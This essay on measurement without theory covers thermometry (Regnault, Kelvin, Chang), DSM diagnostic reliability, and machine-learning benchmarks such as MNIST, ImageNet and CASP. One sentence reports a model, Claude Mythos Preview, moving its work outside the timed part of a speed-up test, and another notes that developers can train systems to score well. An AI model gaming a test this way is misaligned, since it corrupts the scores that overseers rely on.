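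People found the remedy before they could explain it. The chemist Henry Cavendish advised holding the thermometer in the steam rather than the water, since steam gave a steadier reading. It also helped to leave air in the water and not to clean the vessel too thoroughly. Chang points out, in a passage that the NYU notes quote, that ordinary water full of air boils normally in a slightly dirty vessel. An instrument maker could follow these instructions without any theory of how bubbles form.

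### De Luc's mixtures

To check a thermometer between the two marks, De Luc needed water at a known intermediate temperature, so he mixed hot water with cold. If a mass m₁ at temperature t₁ meets a mass m₂ at t₂, and no heat escapes, the mixture should settle at

t = (m₁t₁ + m₂t₂)/(m₁ + m₂).

Mixing equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees should give water at 50 degrees. De Luc used this rule to compare thermometer liquids and published his results in 1772. His scale had 80 degrees between freezing and boiling. When the calculated temperature of the mixture was 40, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Because mercury came closest, he concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

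De Luc's formula assumes that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at every temperature, which theorists of heat disputed. John Dalton noted that hot and cold water shrink slightly when they mix. He thought that the smaller volume could hold less caloric at a given temperature, so the mixture had to be hotter than the formula predicted. René-Just Haüy, like Antoine Lavoisier, thought that some caloric combines with matter and stops affecting the thermometer. He argued that more of it combines at low temperatures, so the mixture had to be cooler than the formula predicted. Modern measurements show that the heat needed per degree varies by only about 1 per cent between freezing and boiling, so De Luc was nearly right, but he couldn't prove it to Dalton or Haüy without a thermometer that they all trusted.

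Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to settle the matter by theory. Many people already favoured air, because experiments in 1802 had shown that all gases expand by the same fraction when they warm by the same amount. That showed only that gases agree with one another. In 1821 Laplace argued from the caloric theory that the pressure of a gas is P = K₁ρ²c² and its temperature is T = K₂ρc², where ρ is the density of the gas, c the free caloric in each molecule, and K₁ and K₂ are constants. Substituting one equation into the other gives

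P = (K₁/K₂)ρT.

In Laplace's caloric theory, the volume of a gas at constant pressure is proportional to its temperature, so an air thermometer gives the true temperature. The modern ideal gas law has the same form, although caloric does not exist. Laplace's contemporaries could not have known that he had reached a sound result from a false theory, and anyone who rejected caloric had no reason to accept the result.

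### Regnault's test

Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist who published his main results in 1847, set a more modest standard, which he called comparability. If thermometers of a given type show the true temperature, they must agree with one another. This test could rule out a type of thermometer but could not prove that one was correct.

Regnault first compared mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass. The left-hand column below gives the reading of an air thermometer, and the other columns show how far each mercury thermometer read above or below it, in degrees Celsius.

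| Air | Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Ordinary glass | Green glass | Swedish glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| 200 | +1.25 | −0.30 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| 250 | +3.00 | +0.05 | +1.85 | +1.44 |
| 300 | +5.72 | +1.08 | – | – |
| 350 | +10.50 | +4.00 | – | – |

In the bottom row, two mercury thermometers differ by 6.5 degrees. Both the mercury and the glass expand, so the reading depends on both, and different kinds of glass expand differently. The thermometers agree at 100 only because their makers marked them there. Since the two mercury thermometers disagree with each other, a reader can see the problem without trusting the air thermometer.

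In Regnault's air thermometer, a fixed volume of air presses harder as it warms. Leaving aside some corrections, such as one for the expansion of the glass, the temperature is

t = 100 · (P(t) − P(0))/(P(100) − P(0)),

where P(t) is the pressure at temperature t. Regnault varied the density of the air. At the freezing point, the air in one thermometer had a pressure of 762.75 millimetres of mercury and the air in the other only 583.07. Both then read 95.57 in the same conditions. Further up, they read 155.99 and 155.82, then 239.17 and 239.21, and finally 339.68 and 339.39. That last difference, 0.29 of a degree, was the largest. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100 degrees. Not every gas would have done as well, since a thermometer filled with an acid gas read 317.73 when the air thermometer read 320.68.

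Some of the air in Regnault's thermometer sat in thin connecting tubes outside the heated bulb, and he measured its temperature with mercury thermometers, although he had just discredited them. Chang defends him by pointing out that the tubes held little air and stayed fairly cool, and that mercury and air agree well at such temperatures. Mercury thermometers were therefore good enough for a small correction near room temperature, even though they were useless at 350 degrees.

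### What the agreement established

Regnault's test relied on very little theory. According to Chang, it assumes that a real physical quantity has only one value in a given situation. No experiment could prove this, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure anything without assuming it. The test required no view about caloric or about how much heat it takes to warm water by one degree. A believer in caloric and someone who thought heat was motion could therefore use the same procedure and accept the same readings while disagreeing about what heat is. This counts against the argument that people who accept an instrument's results must share the wider theory of its subject.

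Agreement among thermometers of one type could not show that their degrees were evenly spaced. If every such thermometer read T²/100 at a true temperature of T, all of them would be correct at 0 and 100 but would read 25 at 50. They would still pass Regnault's test, because they would agree with each other. His experiments showed that an air thermometer's reading hardly depends on how much air is in it. That was a discovery about air, but it could not rule out a shared distortion like this one.

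Regnault was also lucky to get a clear result. If two types of thermometer had passed his test but disagreed, or if every type had failed, he could not have used the test to choose one.

In 1896 the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach drew the stronger conclusion that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people choose one as the standard. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, replies that the choice of air rested on detailed experiments about which thermometers gave reproducible results. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the choice was arbitrary, but Mach could have accepted all of Regnault's figures, because they do not determine how the degrees should be spaced.

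Agreement between different kinds of instrument is better evidence, as with Hacking's two microscopes, but the spread of their readings can still be a poor guide to the size of their error. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which turns a temperature difference into an electric current. He had checked the thermocouple against an air thermometer. He got −40.5°C, and according to the NYU notes, six alcohol thermometers agreed with it to within half a degree. The modern value is about −38.8°C, so the thermocouple and the alcohol thermometers all read more than a degree too low.

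### Epistemic iteration and Kelvin's scale

Chang calls this way of making progress "epistemic iteration". Investigators use an inherited standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. People began with the feeling of hot and cold. In the seventeenth century they built simple instruments that roughly matched the feeling, and these showed that caves are warmer in summer than in winter, though they feel cooler in summer. Later investigators added numbers, and later still Regnault found faults in the mercury thermometers. Chang says in the HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, "We start from where we stand". The starting point can be uncertain as long as it is good enough to reveal its own errors.

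The last step did use theory. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that would not depend on air or any other substance. In 1848 he based one on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines and used Regnault's measurements to calculate it. Carnot's theory treated heat as something that passes through an engine without being used up. James Joule's experiments on turning work into heat undermined that assumption, and Thomson revised his scale. His definition of 1854 is

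T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂,

where Q₁ is the heat that an ideal engine takes in at temperature T₁ and Q₂ is the heat that it gives out at T₂. If the engine takes in 400 units and gives out 300, the two temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3, whatever the engine runs on.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, but Thomson argued that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would give the same scale. He also argued that he could estimate how far a real gas departs from the ideal by forcing it through a porous plug and measuring the change in its temperature. He and Joule did the experiment, but they needed a thermometer to measure the change, so they faced the same circularity as before.

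Relying on an imperfect thermometer to measure the correction did less harm this time because the correction was small. Suppose a gas thermometer needs a correction of 0.2 of a degree, and the experimenter measures it with a thermometer whose degrees are 1 per cent too long. The correction is then wrong by only 0.002 of a degree, and the experimenter can repeat the measurement with the corrected thermometer. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, an old paper from the Royal Society of Edinburgh, Joule and Thomson showed that Regnault's air thermometers agree in practice with the absolute scale.

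Regnault's programme therefore supports the limited conclusion that investigators could find a reliable thermometer without a theory of heat. The thermometer also turned out to be a good one, but they needed a theory to learn that its degrees were evenly spaced, and by then they had been using it for years.

### Disputes about Chang's account

Chang thinks that this kind of progress "cannot mean closer approach to the truth", because nobody can compare a thermometer with temperature itself. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts the history but rejects that conclusion. Someone who measures the boiling point of water cannot rescue a bad result by redrawing boundaries, as someone classifying animals can, because the distance between two numbers is fixed before the experiment begins. If repeated readings come closer together, or methods based on different theories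 give the same value, the world must be stable at that point.

Isaac's argument works better for the boiling point than for the scale between the fixed points. The imaginary thermometers that read T²/100 also give stable numbers, and greater precision would not expose their distortion. Checking whether different methods converge might expose it, provided the methods rest on different assumptions.

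Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, disputes the start of Chang's account, which says that instruments corrected our sensations. Norsen thinks the sensations were never wrong. On a winter morning, metal feels colder than wood at the same temperature because it draws heat from the hand faster. How warm something feels depends on several things, and the thermometer isolates one of them. If Norsen is right, early investigators were gradually working out what they were measuring as well as how to measure it. That would make the case more relevant to fields that have a test but no clear account of what it tests.

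The conference abstract *measurement hermeneutics and standardization* argues that Chang and other philosophers give too little weight to interpretation. On this view, people never stop interpreting their measures, and standards are settled only temporarily.

### Why heat was a favourable case

Regnault had an advantage over researchers who test AI models, because the physical behavior he studied did not change. Water boils at the same temperature in Paris and London if the pressure is the same, and it will do so next year. An experimenter can put two thermometers in one bath to compare them at the same temperature, and can easily heat the bath again if the result looks odd. Tests of AI models are often easy to repeat too, but developers replace the models every few months, so researchers have less time to refine each test.

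An AI model can also change a test's result by responding to the test, which water cannot do. Claude Mythos Preview did this when it moved its work outside the timed part of Anthropic's speed-up test. A cold thermometer does take a little heat from the water it measures, but an experimenter can calculate the loss or use a smaller thermometer.

Tal doubts that iteration would work in the same way for questionnaires about well-being or quality of life. Researchers can make the answers more stable, but whether a questionnaire measures the right thing is partly an ethical question, and people sometimes give more useful answers when the questions stay open-ended. Lavelle (2023), in *Growth From Uncertainty*, is more hopeful about psychology. She applies Chang's idea to research on whether infants understand that other people can hold false beliefs, and argues that such a programme can make progress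 despite many failed replications. She may be right, but iteration fits both research whose instruments eventually agreed and research whose instruments have not agreed yet, so psychologists cannot use it to predict whether theirs ever will.

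## Psychiatric diagnosis without an agreed account of causes

Psychiatrists also agreed on a standard before they had a theory, but unlike thermometry after Kelvin, psychiatry still lacks one. For most mental disorders, no blood test, brain scan or gene can confirm a diagnosis. American psychiatrists nevertheless share one manual, the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). Its third edition, DSM-III (1980), listed the symptoms clinicians should look for and mostly left their causes open.

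### One manual for rival schools

In the 1950s, American asylums, prisons, the Army, the Navy and the veterans' hospitals each had their own official classification of mental disorders, according to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*. The American Psychiatric Association published the first DSM in 1952 to unify them. *An insider's view of the new diagnostic and statistical manual* reports that this edition and the second, published in 1968, gave no specific criteria and drew heavily on psychoanalysis, then the dominant school. For example, DSM-II described depressive neurosis as an excessive reaction to an inner conflict or to an identifiable event such as a loss. A psychiatrist who did not believe in inner conflicts could hardly apply that definition as written.

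By the 1970s other schools were challenging psychoanalysis, and critics inside and outside the profession complained that psychiatric diagnoses were unreliable. The government and insurers were also cutting back. *A brief historicity of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* attributes the cuts partly to a belief that the lack of a uniform classification led to loose research and needless spending. In *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis*, the historian Hannah Decker explains that Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist in charge of DSM-III, wanted to establish beyond doubt that psychiatry was part of medicine.

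DSM-III replaced the loose descriptions with checklists, following criteria that a group in St Louis had published in 1972. To diagnose major depression, a clinician had to find low mood or a loss of interest, along with at least four of eight listed symptoms, such as poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating, nearly every day for two weeks. A psychoanalyst might trace those symptoms to an early loss, a biological psychiatrist to brain chemistry and a behaviourist to learned habits, but all three could check for the same symptoms. Some diagnoses, such as post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), did include a cause, since the patient must have gone through a traumatic event.

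DSM-III's developers knew that a common vocabulary would not show that the disorders were real. According to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*, they had too little information to validate the categories, so they postponed validation and hoped it would follow once clinicians agreed on diagnoses.

Psychiatrists did not agree on the signs of schizophrenia before the new manual came out. For *Diagnosing schizophrenia in 1980*, researchers sent questionnaires to 1,227 American psychiatrists as the manual was being published, and 301 replied. Only four kinds of symptom reached 50 per cent agreement. The low response rate makes the figures rough, but they suggest that the manual did more to create a common standard than to record an existing one.

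### Cohen's kappa

If two clinicians see the same patients, the simplest measure of their agreement is the share of patients on whom they agree. This can be misleading, because they would sometimes agree by luck. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

When two clinicians each see the same 100 patients and decide whether each one is depressed, a kappa of 1 means they agree on every patient, and a kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

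| | Second clinician: yes | Second clinician: no |
|---|---|---|
| First clinician: yes | 20 | 10 |
| First clinician: no | 10 | 60 |

The two clinicians agree on 80 of the 100 patients, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each says yes to 30 per cent of patients. If they did so at random, they would both say yes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the time and both say no 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

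Now suppose the disorder is rarer. Each clinician diagnoses it in ten of the 100 patients, but never in the same ones. They still agree on the 80 patients whom neither diagnoses, but chance agreement is now 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, so kappa is −0.11. Kappa also depends on how common a disorder is among the patients, so two clinics with equally careful staff can get different values.

### Agreement before and after DSM-III

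For *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (1962), Beck, Ward and colleagues had pairs of psychiatrists independently examine 153 patients. The pairs agreed on the specific diagnosis for 54 per cent of patients, more than in comparable studies. When both psychiatrists felt certain, they agreed 81 per cent of the time. These figures are raw percentages, not kappas, so they are not directly comparable with the later results.

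In *DSM-III field trials*, Spitzer, Forman and Nee (1979) reported on 281 adults diagnosed using a draft of DSM-III. For the main psychiatric disorders, the overall kappa was 0.78 when two clinicians attended the same interview and 0.66 when they interviewed the patient separately. The second figure is more informative because a patient may tell two interviewers different things. For personality disorders and specific developmental disorders together, the corresponding kappas were 0.61 and 0.54.

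The Association used a stricter design for DSM-5, the edition of 2013. Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, describe trials at eleven academic centres. Staff there screened patients as they arrived and randomly assigned each of them to two clinicians, who interviewed them on separate occasions in their usual way without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The trials used a version of kappa that treats the two clinicians as interchangeable, which gives the same values in the examples above. The samples were large enough to give usable results for 23 diagnoses, including these:

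| Diagnosis | Overall kappa | Kappas at individual centres |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder, such as dementia | 0.78 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Autism spectrum disorder (children) | 0.69 | 0.66, 0.72 |
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.75, 0.34 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.50, 0.39 |
| Major depressive disorder (adults) | 0.28 | 0.42, 0.27, 0.25, 0.13 |
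| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one centre only |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (adults) | −0.004 | 0.19, −0.04 |

The kappa for depression, 0.28, is startlingly low for such a common diagnosis. If each clinician diagnoses depression in 30 per cent of patients, the second confirms only about half of the first one's diagnoses. The criteria had not changed since the previous edition, so the revision did not cause the disagreement. An editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, points out that the criteria cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment, and that many depressed patients are also anxious. Regier and colleagues add that two clinicians may agree that a patient has PTSD, but one may also diagnose depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder while the other attributes all the symptoms to PTSD.

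Flaws in the DSM-III trials make them a poor basis for concluding that psychiatrists had become worse at diagnosis since 1979. In a reply to critics, the statistician Helena Kraemer and her colleagues on the DSM-5 trials noted that clinicians in the DSM-III trials had chosen their own patients, and that nobody had checked that the two opinions were independent. Both problems tend to raise kappa. The samples were also tiny. Four diagnoses had a perfect kappa of 1.00, each based on three patients or fewer.

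Before the DSM-5 results came out, Kraemer's group suggested that a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 would be "acceptable". In *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (2012), Spitzer, Williams and Endicott objected that researchers had long regarded anything below 0.4 as poor. Kraemer's group had pointed to similar kappas elsewhere in medicine, such as 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections in children. Spitzer and his colleagues replied that the skin researchers themselves had called their result poor. Kraemer's group thought that a standard should reflect how reliable useful diagnoses are in practice. Both sides used kappa, but how much agreement is enough depends on the consequences of a wrong diagnosis, which kappa does not measure.

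### Trials, surveys and insurance

The shared checklists made it easier to run a study at several hospitals. A company testing an antidepressant could ask each hospital to recruit patients who met the same criteria, and another team could repeat the trial later. But companies often chose patients with only one disorder. At one DSM-5 trial centre in Houston, most patients with depression, PTSD, alcohol use disorder or generalised anxiety also had at least one of the other three, so results from single-disorder trials may not apply to them.

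Epidemiologists could also use the criteria to count disorders in the general population. Soon after DSM-III appeared, a large American survey, the Epidemiologic Catchment Area study, found that many people met the criteria for several disorders. DSM-III's ranking of disorders had hidden much of this overlap, because a diagnosis of schizophrenia or major depression ruled out a lower-ranked one such as panic disorder. The survey showed how much information this rule discarded, and later editions dropped part of it. Researchers had used the categories to find a fault in them, which is a small example of Chang's epistemic iteration. The change may also have lowered kappas, because clinicians now had more diagnoses to disagree about.

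American insurers also adopted the manual, and use it to decide which treatments to pay for. They need to know only whether a claim meets a recognised standard, not what causes depression.

### Reliability without validity

Spitzer had seen the limits of agreement years before DSM-III. Spitzer and Fleiss (1974), in *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, wrote that a reliable system may still be invalid, but that an unreliable one must be. Classical test theory makes the point more precise. If the two clinicians' errors are independent, the correlation r between one clinician's diagnosis and anything else, including an underlying cause, obeys

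|r| ≤ √κ.

For depression, with a kappa of 0.28, the limit on the correlation is about 0.53, and for PTSD it is about 0.82. A perfect kappa would raise the limit to 1, but the true correlation could still be 0. Doctors might agree perfectly on who has a fever, to use an example from Regier and colleagues, yet group together patients with quite different infections.

The DSM-5 criteria for depression require at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or a loss of interest. That allows 227 combinations, and two patients with the same diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. They could still share a cause, as patients with different symptoms of the same infection do, but meeting the same criteria is no reason to assume it.

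Psychiatrists have other ways to test a category. In 1970 Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, of the St Louis group, proposed checking whether a disorder runs in families, follows a typical course, responds to a particular treatment and shows up in laboratory tests. If these different tests all identified the same patients, the category would probably correspond to something real, for the same reason that Hacking trusted dots he could see with two microscopes. For most disorders, the tests have not agreed so closely.

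Steven Hyman, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), blamed the decision to use categories at all. DSM-III took no position on what causes disorders, but it assumed that they are separate from one another and from normal life. In 2013 he told The New York Times that the result was "an absolute scientific nightmare", because many people who receive five diagnoses have one underlying condition. If he is right, rival schools could share the manual only because none of them had to defend that assumption.

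### Insel's criticism and the Research Domain Criteria

The dispute became public in April 2013, a few weeks before DSM-5 appeared. In *Transforming Diagnosis* (2013), Thomas Insel, then director of NIMH, a major government funder of psychiatric research, granted that the manual gave clinicians a common language. But he wrote that it lacked validity because it rested on a consensus about clusters of symptoms, not on any objective laboratory measure. He compared this to diagnosing patients by the nature of their chest pain, and said NIMH would direct its research away from the DSM categories.

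The intended alternative was the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), which NIMH had begun in early 2009 (Cuthbert and Insel, 2013). RDoC starts from functions of the mind and brain instead of diagnoses. Insel listed five domains: negative valence (such as fear), positive valence (such as the response to reward), cognition, social processes, and arousal. A conventional study of depression might compare patients who meet the DSM criteria with healthy people. An RDoC study might recruit everyone at a mood clinic, whatever their diagnosis, measure how strongly each responds to a reward, and look for genes or brain activity that correlate with the response.

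David Kupfer, who led the work on DSM-5, replied that the manual was the strongest system currently available and gave clinicians a common language (Psychiatric News, *David Kupfer, M.D., Responds to Criticism of DSM-5 by NIMH Director*, 2013). Scientific American's *Psychiatry in Crisis!* objected that Insel was rejecting one system before its replacement existed. This was a strong objection for clinicians, who had patients to treat in the meantime, but a weaker one for funders, because researchers who recruit only by the existing categories will have trouble finding better ones. Two weeks after Insel's post, he and the Association's president-elect issued a joint statement describing the two systems as complementary.

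Kupfer and Insel disagreed less than it seemed from the headlines. Spitzer and Fleiss had defined validity as usefulness for a system's various purposes, which included communication and understanding causes. Kupfer was defending the manual as a tool for communication, while Insel was criticising it as a tool for understanding causes.

Abandoning the DSM's categories did not produce agreement either. RDoC now has rivals, including HiTOP, which uses statistics to group symptoms that tend to occur together, and the network approach, which treats a disorder as a set of symptoms that cause one another. *Psychiatry's New Validity Crisis* argues that each framework has its own standard of validity, so their results are hard to combine into a shared conclusion. The DSM could avoid this difficulty by postponing the question of validity.

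### Plans for the next manual

In January 2026 the Association published five papers on the manual's future. Its announcement, *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), explains that a future assessment might have four parts: the patient's circumstances, biological factors, diagnoses at different levels of detail, and symptoms that occur across many disorders. The Association also proposed renaming the manual the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*. WBHM (2026), a public radio station, reported that the next version would be an online "living document" and that there was no strict timeline.

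In *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM*, Oquendo, Abi-Dargham and colleagues (2026) call the criticism about validity "valid" but say the field has no solution ready to adopt. They are considering a move away from "theoretical agnosticism" towards a manual that treats biology, environment and their interaction as the main determinants of mental disorders, though they admit that it is very early for most biological markers. Bruce Cuthbert, who explained RDoC with Insel in 2013, is the first author of the accompanying paper on biology, so RDoC and the DSM have moved closer together.

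Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (2026) argues that the plans for the DSM don't settle whether its diagnoses are valid, and that research, treatment and insurance all suffer as a result. This criticism seems right about the plans so far, because clinicians can record a patient's income, blood markers and quality of life beside a diagnosis of depression without showing that the diagnosis identifies a single condition.

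### How a classification becomes hard to change

The Association cannot simply replace the categories when it has better evidence. Much of the evidence about treatment comes from patients selected by DSM diagnosis, so a new classification would leave doctors unsure which results still applied. Payment can be just as great an obstacle. DSM-5 dropped Rett syndrome, which earlier editions had listed with autism, after geneticists found its cause. Oquendo and colleagues report that some American insurers then stopped paying to treat its psychiatric symptoms, so a discovery that was supposed to make diagnosis sounder made it harder for some patients to get care.

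Institutions can come to rely on a shared classification before anyone knows whether its categories correspond to causes, so its wide use is poor evidence that they do. Even so, psychiatrists had good reason not to wait for a theory in 1980. The field still lacks an agreed one, and without a shared classification, trials and surveys would have been much harder to compare.

The comparison with AI tests is limited because psychiatrists had to work hard to make two people reach the same diagnosis, whereas two laboratories can often get nearly the same score by running the same program on the same model. Such agreement between laboratories is even weaker evidence of validity than a high kappa. Agreement is harder to achieve when people judge a model's answers, and kappa is as useful there as it is in a clinic.

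AI researchers can also check a test's validity by copying a model, training a particular fault into the copy and seeing whether the test finds it. Psychiatrists cannot do the equivalent, because it would be unethical to induce schizophrenia in a patient to check the diagnostic criteria. A test that finds planted faults might still miss those that arise in ordinary training, but the experiment provides some evidence of validity without requiring a general theory of deep learning.

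In another respect, AI researchers are worse off than psychiatrists. A patient who needs insurance cover may have a reason to report symptoms that meet the diagnostic criteria, but AI developers build the systems they test and can train them to score well.

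## Common tests in machine learning, from speech recognition to coding

DARPA, the US defence research agency, introduced tests in the 1980s specifically to get researchers to build systems that scored well. AI researchers had been making promises to the agency for more than twenty years, and it had no good way to tell which of them were making progress.

### Promises without a test

Freiesleben and Zezulka report that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work DARPA supported, asked a group of students to build a large part of an artificial visual system in one summer. According to Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history based on interviews, archives and publication counts, researchers disagreed about what they were trying to build. John McCarthy thought intelligence was logical reasoning. Minsky thought it emerged when many limited modules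 worked together. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to copy how people think, and Frank Rosenblatt built networks loosely modelled on neurons. They mostly demonstrated their ideas on toy problems such as puzzles and simulated blocks, and success on these rarely carried over to larger problems.

DARPA gave the leading groups large grants with few conditions. In the 1980s, its programme managers often could not assess the work, and researchers avoided embarrassing one another in front of them. A history that DARPA commissioned reports that managers judged it by body language and nervousness. Then expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, failed to do what companies had promised, and much of the funding ended.

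By the 1980s, speech recognition had a bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and accused its promoters of selling it with glamour and deceit. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed a competition in which each team would transcribe recordings it had never heard. The most accurate team would win the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods. His colleague Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987. (The textbook chapter *Datasets* credits Wayne with both proposing and organising the competition.) In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) calls the emphasis on evaluation "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and argues that nobody in America could have funded any other sort of programme at the time.

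Two systems entered the first contest. A team at Carnegie Mellon University had written rules about language into theirs. The company BBN used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states, each of which makes some sounds more likely than others. The program estimates the probabilities from recordings and then chooses the words for which

P(words) × P(sounds | words)

is largest. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". To everyone's surprise BBN won narrowly, and the following year, with five more teams invited, the statistical approach won decisively.

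Koch and Peterson conclude that the contests showed statistical methods to be more effective than rules. A linguist could have accepted every score and still rejected that conclusion, because the contests only showed which method transcribed more words with the computers and data of the late 1980s. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s but had won nothing before then, because computers were too slow and recordings too scarce to train them.

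### How the common task method works

Researchers call this arrangement the common task method, or benchmarking. Every entrant starts with the same public training data. TIMIT, one of the earliest speech collections, was DARPA-funded and held about five hours of speech from 630 people, who each read ten sentences. A laboratory that could not afford to record its own speakers could still train a system, and nobody could attribute a rival's success to better recordings.

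The organisers hide the test data, so that a system gains nothing by memorising the training examples. Netflix was especially careful about this in the competition it ran from 2006 to 2009 to predict its customers' film ratings. It kept about three million ratings secret. It used half to update a public ranking and the other half to choose the winner. Entrants could learn a little about the first half by watching their position change, but they could not tune their systems to the second half.

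Everyone also has to accept one score, which should be simple enough for a computer to calculate. In speech recognition it is usually the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I)/N,

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words and N the number of words in the correct transcript. One TIMIT sentence is "Nothing is as offensive as innocence". A system that hears "incense" for "innocence" makes one error in six words. So does a system that drops the first "as", although a reader would still understand the sentence. Researchers knew that such measures were crude, but the same crude measure applied to everyone.

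Finally, somebody publishes a ranking. In the 1990s Yann LeCun kept one on his website for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 images in its usual test set. These are some of the entries from February 1999:

| Method | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 5.0 |
| Neural network with 300 hidden units | 4.7 |
| Best support vector machine | 0.8 |
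| LeNet-5, a deeper neural network | 0.8 |
| Several LeNet-4 networks combined | 0.7 |

These methods have little in common. Nearest neighbours finds the training images most like the new one and copies their labels. Support vector machines had mathematical guarantees that many theorists admired. LeNet had no such guarantees but did just as well, since the difference between error rates of 0.7% and 0.8% is only about ten test images.

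Supporters of these methods could compete on equal terms because the scoring program compares only the systems' answers, not how they reached them. This kind of testing suited a field whose schools of thought had argued for decades without result. Church recalled that researchers who had objected to DARPA testing them twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

### Winning without a theory

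ImageNet is the best-known test of this kind. Its usual version has about 1.3 million labelled images in 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog but only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). About 49,000 online workers labelled the larger collection it comes from. The main score was top-5 error, the share of images whose right label was not among a system's five best guesses.

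In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the annual ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Koch and Peterson point out that AlexNet's design was nearly the same as that of a network LeCun had built in 1989. Its builders had made it far larger, with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000, and trained it on graphics chips made for video games. They had no new theory of why such networks learn, but their rivals could see from the error rates that they had lost, and many switched to neural networks.

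Biologists have a similar contest for proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for decades researchers have tried to predict the shape from the sequence. Since 1994 the organisers of CASP, the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction, have collected proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out, or soon will, but have not yet published. Teams receive only the sequences. The usual score is

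GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the team places within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If the four percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is about 84.

Some teams simulated the physical forces in the chain, some looked for amino acids that had changed together during evolution, and others trained neural networks. In 2020 DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92, far ahead of everyone else, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold predicts the final shape but doesn't explain how a chain reaches it out of an enormous number of possibilities. A chemist who wants to know where a drug might bind can often use the prediction without that explanation. Someone who studies how proteins misfold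 also needs to know how the chain folds, so the two may accept the same score but value it very differently.

CASP was unusually well suited to settling the matter. The correct answers came from experiments, mostly with X-rays or electron microscopes, that rely on physics and not on any theory of neural networks. The answers were also not yet public, so nobody could have trained on them.

### Why rankings held up

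ImageNet had no such protection, since researchers tested on the same images for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, though they thought the new images were probably slightly harder. The ranking of the models barely changed, and those that had improved most on the old images had also improved most on the new ones. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old test, the later gains should have shrunk or vanished on the new one.

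Statisticians had reason to expect worse. Suppose someone tests k models on n examples and doesn't look at any result until the end. With 95 per cent confidence, every measured error rate is within

√(ln(40k)/2n)

of the true one. For 10,000 examples that is 1.4 percentage points for one model and only 3.0 points for a million. The guarantee no longer holds if builders use each score to design the next model, which is exactly what they do. In the worst case the distortion then grows roughly as √(k/n), so 10,000 attempts could make a test with 10,000 examples worthless.

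In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes that researchers put test data on the internet, although statistical theory called for keeping it locked away. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Yet models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a data set that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet model designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

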